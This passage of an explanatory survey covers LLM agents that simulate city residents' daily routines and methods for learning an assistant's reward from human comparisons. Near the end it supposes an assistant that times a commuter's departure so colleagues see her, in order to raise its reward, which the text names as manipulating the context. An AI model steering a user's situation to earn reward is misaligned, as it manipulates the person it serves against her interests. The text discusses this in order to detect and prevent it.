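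To test realism, CitySim had another language model, GPT-4o, compare pairs of daily routines, and it more often rated CitySim's as more human than those of earlier simulators. CitySim's agents also spent about as much time on work, travel, housework and sleep as people in a national survey, and the number of trips they made in each hour was close to real records.

Two planners from 2026 use values instead of needs. Both start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and hedonism. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten to seven for an agent alone in a house, and gives each agent a fixed weight for each value. The agent tries to maximise the weighted sum of its gains, so this is an ordinary additive model in which a language model supplies the scores. The agent's needs affect the size of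 the gains. An exhausted agent with a high weight on achievement sleeps first, because sleep brings a larger gain in security when the agent is tired.

The new agent averaged 17.1 on this measure, and D2A averaged 11.9. But the new agent had planned its behaviour to maximise the measure, and a language model did the scoring. The methods hardly differed in how well the agents' behaviour reflected their assigned values. People who watched the new agent could guess the order of its values better than chance, but this does not show whether a person with the same values would spend the day the same way.

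Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, instead collected 1.1 million records of real behaviour from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. A language model trained on these records generates several possible actions, and a separate program, also trained on them, picks the one that best fits the person's values in that situation. They tested the system on users whose records they had excluded from training.

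| Method | Next place correct | Review rating correct | Variance of values compared with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play from a description | 5% | 35% | +10% |
| Role-play with the most prompted reasoning | 2% | 42% | −41% |
| Language model trained on records | 23% | 43% | +19% |
| Trained model with value-based selection | 32% | 47% | +1% |

Training on records produced most of the improvement in predicting places, and selection by values added a further 9 points. The last column matters more for simulating a population. Asking the language model to reason at length about an agent's psychology made the agents more alike and more extreme, so a simulated city would have too few people near the middle of the range.

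### Plausible days and real journeys

A simulated day can be plausible without being typical. If every agent in a city cycled to work, a judge who read their diaries one at a time might find nothing wrong. Judges can also favour caricature. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that a language model may rate an overly aggressive reply as a good portrayal of an irritable person, because the judge shares the biases of the model that wrote the reply. The choice of judge also matters. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which examines whether agents keep the values assigned to them, human raters agreed more with one language model's judgments than with another's. Using human judges doesn't solve the problem of typicality. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), three evaluators gave the full version of an agent 4.57 out of 5 for credibility, but that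 score doesn't measure how many people live like that.

In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) compared simulated journeys with real ones in Paris and Shanghai. They tested AgentSociety, an open-source simulator, and their own reconstruction of CitySim, which builds on AgentSociety but whose code is not public. Each simulation had about 500 agents, with homes and workplaces taken from real people's records. For Shanghai, they also drew a second sample of 500 real people to see how much two groups from the same city differ by chance. The errors below are roughly the average amount by which the values in one group would have to change to match the distribution of values in the other.

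| Compared with the first Shanghai sample | Trip length | Trip duration | Time spent at each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety | 8.7 km | 9.3 min | 4.8 hours |
| CitySim (reconstructed) | 4.0 km | 19.3 min | 36.4 hours |
| Second sample of real people | 0.5 km | 0.3 min | 0.3 hours |

Both simulators matched the real sample much less closely than a second group of real people did. In Paris, AgentSociety reproduced the shares of visits for work, leisure and other purposes quite well, but activity in many areas peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late. GPT-4o had rated CitySim's routines as more plausible than AgentSociety's, yet the reconstructed CitySim was less accurate on timing in Shanghai and on the purposes of visits in Paris. This result applies to the original CitySim only if the reconstruction is faithful.

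The second sample also helps avoid blaming a simulator for differences that are due to chance. Santos and colleagues divided Shanghai into large areas and compared the flows of people between them. AgentSociety's overlap with the real flows was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even the second group of real people scored only 0.30.

Some of these errors come from the map rather than the agents' motives. AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, including distant ones that served no food. On the Paris map, 57 per cent of the listed places were things like benches, bicycle parking and waste baskets. A modeller who responded to the resulting long trips by increasing the penalty for travel would be distorting the reward to make up for a faulty map.

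### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys in place of people, which would be a cheap way to estimate an agent's needs and weights. James Bisbee and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having ChatGPT rate social and political groups while posing as different Americans. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but they varied less, and small changes in the prompt's wording altered them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had better results the same year with agents based on long interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents matched their interviewees' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later. Detailed information about a person seems to help much more than a list of demographic facts, but collecting it took a two-hour interview, and a planner could use that time to ask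 the survey questions directly.

Bougie and Watanabe gave agents the profiles of 1,200 Japanese survey respondents, ran them for three simulated weeks, and had them answer the same well-being questions as the respondents. The agents scored 0.36 on sorting into five levels of well-being, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the respondents' real activities and locations scored 0.45. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026), a successor to CitySim, raised the agents' score to 0.43. A newer language model may account for some of this gain, since CitySim itself scored 0.38 in the same comparison.

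Given these results, language models are useful for drafting a questionnaire or finding attributes that a modeller has overlooked. They are a poor basis for estimating how much weights vary between people, because their answers tend to vary too little.

### Calibrating and testing the reward

CityReal adjusts its agents to match real statistics by rewriting their instructions. A search program compares the simulated population with the real one, picks a group of agents, and has a language model add a mild tendency to their instructions. The program then reruns the simulation and favours changes that bring the statistics closer. The score also penalises implausible individuals and loss of variety. Bougie and colleagues credit this calibration for the close match with the time-use survey and hourly trips, so those matches are weak evidence about behaviour the calibration did not target.

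Other parts of CityReal have numbers that a modeller could estimate directly. It chooses destinations within an area by a formula equivalent to the logit rule, with weights on features such as price, crowding and past satisfaction, and a penalty proportional to ln(1 + distance). A reward built from needs and attributes has the same advantage over written instructions. One way to calibrate and test it is as follows:

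1. Check the map, opening hours and travel times first, by making agents follow some real people's diaries. If the trips come out too long, the fault is not in the reward.
2. Set whatever the data can fix directly, such as how quickly tiredness builds up, and list the few numbers that remain: targets, weights, the discount factor and the consistency parameter.
3. Set aside some people, and at least one change in circumstances, such as a new fare.
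4. Adjust the remaining numbers until the simulation matches the other people's records. Match the spread between people as well as the averages, and the order and timing of activities as well as their totals.
5. Predict the behaviour that was set aside, and compare the errors with those of a second real sample and of a simple model without needs.
6. Change one need and compare the response with that of real people in the same state.

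The last step can distinguish between rules that fit ordinary days equally well. Suppose diaries show that after losing three hours of sleep, commuters like ours cycle on 12 per cent of mornings, take the bus on 37 per cent and drive on 50 per cent. Raising the weight on ease from 0.3 to 0.4 reproduces these figures, with the other weights and the consistency parameter unchanged. If the weight rises steadily with lost sleep, commuters who lose an hour and a half should cycle on 17 per cent of mornings. If tiredness counts only beyond a threshold, as in *Humanoid Agents* and CitySim, and an hour and a half is below it, they should still cycle on 22 per cent. A modeller would need more than 400 mornings after an hour and a half of lost sleep to have a good chance of distinguishing the two rules, which is too many for one commuter but easy to collect from a few hundred.

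## Setting the reward of an assistant that learns from people

A simulated commuter should put off cycling if the real one does. An assistant that plans the real commuter's mornings needs a different reward function, because an accurate prediction of her habits can be a poor guide to what would benefit her. The two functions may share attributes, but an attribute that helps predict her choices doesn't necessarily belong in the function the assistant maximizes for her.

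Leaving an attribute out can change the recommendation completely. All the totals below use the weights that predict her behaviour.

| Attributes the assistant counts | Cycle | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease, comfort and approval | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Ease and comfort only | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Comfort and approval only | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

An assistant that ignores approval will send her by car, and one that ignores her dislike of effort will send her by bicycle. Records of her past trips can't show which row to use, because those trips are the same whichever attributes ought to count.

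### Which preferences should count

John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that we should give no weight to antisocial preferences, such as envy and malice, when we add up people's utilities. He thought our duty to help others comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Under this rule, the commuter's wish for her colleagues' respect would count, but a wish to see a rival arrive soaked would not.

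Harsanyi also excluded preferences that rest on factual mistakes or careless reasoning. Suppose the commuter wrongly thinks her colleagues notice how she travels. The assistant should then correct the three options' approval scores, which would bring them closer together. But it has no reason to change the weight she puts on being respected.

In 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences and argued that it can respect people's own wishes, since people have preferences about their preferences. If the commuter wishes she cared less about what colleagues think, an assistant that left approval out would be doing as she wants. But she might claim to wish this because it sounds admirable, in which case her desire for approval would be the reason for leaving approval out. Her colleagues may also be less helpful if they think less of her for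 driving, whether or not the assistant counts their opinion. It seems safest to leave approval out only if she asks for that after seeing how it would change her trips.

Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) describes commitment, a motive that leads people to choose something they expect to be worse for themselves than an available alternative, for example out of duty. If the commuter cycles because she thinks driving through a crowded city is wrong, an assistant designed to serve only her welfare would spare her the ride and defeat her purpose. An assistant acting for her should therefore take her commitments into account.

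Sharing things out among several people is different, because adding up everything they want can count some people's interests more than once. If two friends of one employee both want her to have the last seat in a shared car, her interest is counted three times, and that of a friendless employee once. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, therefore distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, and note that Harsanyi's theorem about adding utilities applies most naturally to the first kind.

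Tiredness makes people worse off, so the assistant should count effort, but the weight on effort that predicts behaviour may be far too large. With such a weight, the retirement-plan form described earlier would count as a loss of almost $14,000, and an assistant that used this figure would advise employees not to enrol. The assistant could instead use the weight that the commuter chooses when planning next month's trips. That weight could be too small, since people planning ahead may forget how tired they will be, so the assistant should ask again after some of the rides.

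Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to taking preferences as the target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves those reasons out, so an assistant can't tell how the person would want it to treat a new option. Asking what she would prefer if she knew more deals with some changes of mind, but not with genuine changes in values or with people who have learned to prefer the few options they have. For example, a commuter whose city has never had a safe cycle lane may sincerely report no interest in cycling. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of current preferences might even shift them towards something easier to satisfy.

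They propose instead to align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the person values, leave hard choices to her, and refuse to harm others. This is sensible advice for when the weights are uncertain, but an assistant that books a trip still needs some weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value for another, such as travel planning. For the commuter's assistant, their argument is therefore more about what the reward should include than about whether to have one.

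### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language-model assistants usually start by training the assistant on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward to people's comparisons of its answers, using the logit rule. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty helps because the learned reward is unreliable for answers unlike any that people compared.

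An assistant can make bad recommendations when its data leave out something that affected the comparisons. The commuter took the hard route on 70 per cent of mornings when colleagues were watching and 10 per cent when she was alone. An assistant that learns from equal numbers of both, with no record of the audience, will estimate a rate of 40 per cent, which is wrong for both situations, and always recommend the easy route. If her preferences were the same but three-quarters of the recorded mornings had an audience, the pooled rate would be 55 per cent and the assistant would always recommend the hard route, even when she was alone and would refuse it nine times out of ten.

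In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for a variable that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the data used to fit the reward. It may be the identity of the person comparing, the criterion that person used, or a momentary mistake. They prove that a reward fitted to comparisons of random pairs ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

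This rule can give odd results, because removing an option that the commuter never ranks first can change which option the learned reward puts first. Suppose the data also include a long detour. On the 60 per cent of mornings when she has an audience, she ranks the hard route first, the easy route second and the detour last. On the other mornings, when she is alone, she ranks the easy route first, the detour second and the hard route last. The hard route wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The easy route wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the hard route and all of those with the detour, an average of 70 per cent, so the learned reward puts it first. If the developer deletes the detour from the data, the hard route comes first.

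The Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for university applicants whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information annoys 80 per cent of them, lowering their utility by 1 unit, and is worth 20 units to the rest. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but people prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the assistant learns not to mention it. No method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

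If the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every option, however, the learned ranking generally agrees with average utility. Ordinary carelessness is therefore less of a worry than a variable, such as the commuter's audience, that favours one option. Answers can also be dishonest, because someone who knows that the developer will pool them can gain influence by misreporting a preference.

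### When the smaller group loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that an assistant trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what would be best for a group with distinctive preferences. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They also trained a single reward model on comparisons from two groups of users simulated by the language model GPT-4, and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column averages these rates, weighting each group by its size.

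| Majority to minority | Correct for majority | Correct for minority | Correct for the average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the model was right less than half the time for the minority, which is worse than guessing. But its accuracy for the average user was the same as with equal groups, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

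Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy first assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best fits that user's comparisons, refits the models, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In a small experiment, 80 per cent of the comparisons favoured cheerful film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced cheerful but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both cheerful and short.

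In one test with a larger language model, GPT-4 judged answers by the minority's standards. It preferred the new method's answers to the original model's 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for single-reward training on 10:1 data. The majority did no worse under the new method (57.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for single-reward training). But single-reward training on equal numbers from each group achieved 52 per cent for the minority, so balancing the data would have closed almost half the gap. The test used only 50 prompts, and simulated users with opposite tastes are probably easier to sort into groups than real ones.

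Serving the worst-off group first is a moral choice that people may not want. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to pick one drink for two guests after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each drink. In their illustration, one drink is worth 8 to one guest and 5 to the other, and another is worth 11 and 4. The second has the higher total, but the first is better for the less happy guest. Concern for the less happy guest explained participants' choices best, somewhat better than maximising the total did. When participants were told that they were players in the task themselves, their choices moved towards maximising the total. A developer who asks people how an assistant should treat a group may therefore get different answers from onlookers than from members of the group.

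### Keeping the rewards apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. If people disagree about an answer for reasons absent from the data, its distribution is wide. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They measured how often the reward favoured a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, and how often it agreed with people about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

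| Reward | Trained on | Favoured the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| One number | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| One number | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distribution, using its lowest 1% | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its distribution, so that an answer that looked terrible by one criterion could no longer win by scoring well on the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. For the commuter, a distribution would show that something unrecorded affects how she values the hard route, but someone would still have to find out that it was the audience.

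If the developer knows who gave each comparison, or by what criterion, a more direct remedy is to fit a separate reward to each person or criterion. *LEMUR* does this for several "teachers" who disagree. The agent explores, the teachers compare short clips of its behaviour, and the program fits one reward model per teacher. It then trains a set of policies, each weighting the teachers differently, and each user picks one. The tests covered trade-offs between precision and fuel use in landing a spacecraft, between speed and energy use in two simulated robots, and between speed and smoothness in a robot arm closing a drawer. The teachers were programs that compared clips using hidden true rewards.

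Of five rival methods, the two simplest made no progress on any task. One pooled all the comparisons into a single reward, and the other learned a separate reward for each teacher and then maximised the average. So the agent needed to be able to follow different weights as well as learn separate rewards, perhaps because averaging the rewards of a teacher who wants speed and one who wants slowness leaves little to learn from.

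The scoring favoured *LEMUR* over methods with one policy because it used the policy in the set that suited each teacher best, so a set can satisfy one teacher with a fast robot and the other with a slow one. A fairer baseline also had six policies but pooled the teachers' comparisons. The researchers compared the two methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that at least one policy matches or beats. *LEMUR* was clearly ahead on one robot (3.7 million against 2.3 million) and within one standard deviation of the baseline on the other three tasks. In a small trial, the researchers themselves acted as the teachers. Each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and the robots learned visibly different ways of running.

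That rival follows *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025). In the paper's version, one policy takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining. The operator of an energy storage system, for instance, could give cost more weight when electricity is expensive. During training, a teacher compares two clips under stated weights, such as 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for the life of the equipment.

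Mu and colleagues compared this method with a learner that received the true rewards. The method roughly matched that learner's average utility on three standard tasks, though on one of them it found a poorer range of trade-offs. It did better than that learner at managing an energy store. The teacher was a program that used the same true rewards, so its comparisons contained no extra information about the goal, and the better result suggests only that the learned rewards were easier to learn from. Real people may struggle to say what they would prefer under somebody else's weights, since they adjust their own poorly when an attribute's range changes.

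These methods assume that every comparison has an answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let a person reply that two options are incomparable, which is different from calling them equally good. They treat such replies, which developers often discard as noise, as evidence that each option is better in some respect. If the commuter can't compare the bicycle with the car, that reply helps to locate the conflict between approval and ease, which a forced choice would hide.

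### What weighted sums miss

Mu and colleagues' method and *LEMUR* both choose policies by weighted sums, so they can miss balanced options, such as the tram in the earlier example, which was not best under any weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many such options are missed. In one task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. There are ten trade-offs between value and time that no other policy beats on both counts.

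With 11 settings of the weights, a weighted sum found only the two extremes, the quickest treasure and the richest. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome, found three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps every unbeaten trade-off as it learns, found nine. Yet the weighted sum's two solutions reached 97 per cent of the maximum hypervolume. A method can therefore score well on that measure without finding any compromise between the extremes, which is a reason for caution about the hypervolumes in *LEMUR* too.

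The weighted sum beat the Chebyshev rule on a second task, collecting three kinds of object in four rooms, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. The task had too many situations for Pareto Q-learning to handle. The weighted sum fails badly on the treasure task, but the other methods can fail too.

### The case for one reward

A single reward is easier to train. Drago and colleagues prove that once there are two or more objectives and people may answer "incomparable", no reasonable model of their answers keeps the fitting problem convex, meaning free of inferior solutions where training can get stuck. With separate rewards, the developer also loses the complete ranking of options and the guarantee of a single best policy. The assistant still has to resolve the conflict between ease and approval before it can book a trip.

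Separate rewards also need weights, which can be wrong even if every reward model is right. As with other logit estimates, the scale of a learned reward depends on how consistently people answered. Suppose the developer rewrites the instructions, raters then agree more about approval, and the approval model's scores double. With the old weights, the totals become 0.92 for the bicycle, 0.81 for the bus and 0.62 for the car. The assistant switches from the car to the bicycle, even though people's values have not changed.

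Weights that change with the setting also create a risk that the assistant will manipulate the setting. If approval counts only when colleagues are watching, the best trip is worth 0.58 with an audience and 0.54 without one. An assistant that adds up rewards over the year would gain by timing the commuter's departure so that colleagues see her. Zhi-Xuan et al. describe this as an incentive to manipulate the context. They suggest making outcomes in different contexts incomparable for the assistant, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

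The experiments give some support to a single reward. Chakraborty and colleagues' single model predicted both groups about equally well when the groups were equal, and a single reward trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness lost only 4 points of accuracy on helpfulness. But that reward scored in favour of a quarter of the harmful answers, and the single model predicted the minority poorly when the groups were unequal. One reward seems good enough when people judge by the same standard and the data describe the setting, as might be true of an assistant that serves one commuter and records who is watching. For a product with many kinds of users, the evidence favours separate rewards, or at least separate tests for each group.

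### Building and checking the reward

A developer could put all this together as follows:

1. Separate an attribute if its weight varies with the setting or the person, if the user may want to exclude it, or if a very bad score should rule an option out. For the commuter, approval needs its own reward, while ease and comfort can share one as long as she always trades them at the same rate.
2. Record whatever might have influenced each comparison, including who made it, by what criterion, and who was watching.
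3. Let the user set the weights for decisions that affect only her, by showing her what each setting would do ("you would cycle on two days a week"). The people affected should agree on the rule for shared decisions.
4. Ask her when the answer could change a decision that matters, and otherwise choose the option that can't go far wrong.
5. Test the reward separately for each group and setting, and keep testing it after release.

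For the fourth step, suppose the assistant knows only that the weight on approval lies in the earlier range of 0.40 to 0.48. The bus is then at most 0.01 units worse than the commuter's best option, while the car can be 0.068 units worse and the bicycle 0.06. For one morning, the assistant should book the bus without asking her. If she is about to buy a parking permit for 220 working days, driving could lose her about 15 units in total, so the assistant should ask her first. If she is still torn after thinking about it, the assistant should show her the options without inventing a weight for her.

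The assistant also has to decide how far to trust her answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which overestimating people's consistency did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the commuter slightly prefers the car, by 0.06, but one day picks the bicycle. With a consistency parameter of 10, the probability of that choice under her true weights is 35 per cent. An assistant that assumed a parameter of 100 would calculate a probability of about 1 in 400, and would almost rule out her true weights after a single ride.

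Ghosal and colleagues estimated how consistently people act by having them pursue goals that the researchers already knew. A travel assistant could similarly ask a user which trips she would take if only the price mattered, and count her mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also found that when people act very erratically, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, so the assistant may learn more by asking her to choose between two trips than by watching her travel.

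Several signs suggest that the reward is wrong:

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| She overrides the advice mainly when colleagues are around | The data omit the audience |
| People stay divided about the same answers however many comparisons they make | They are using different criteria |
| Predictions for one group are no better than guessing | A larger group has outvoted it |
| The advice changes when the developer adds an option nobody wants | The pooled reward is following the Borda count |
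| She follows the advice but would not choose it for next month | The reward copies her habits |
| Her routine shifts towards settings that earn more reward | The assistant is manipulating the context |

A reward can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix people's preferences when the data is collected, while the users and the world keep changing. If the commuter's colleagues all buy electric cars and stop disapproving of drivers, the approval scores will be wrong even though her weights have not changed. A developer who kept the attributes separate can correct those scores without changing the rest.
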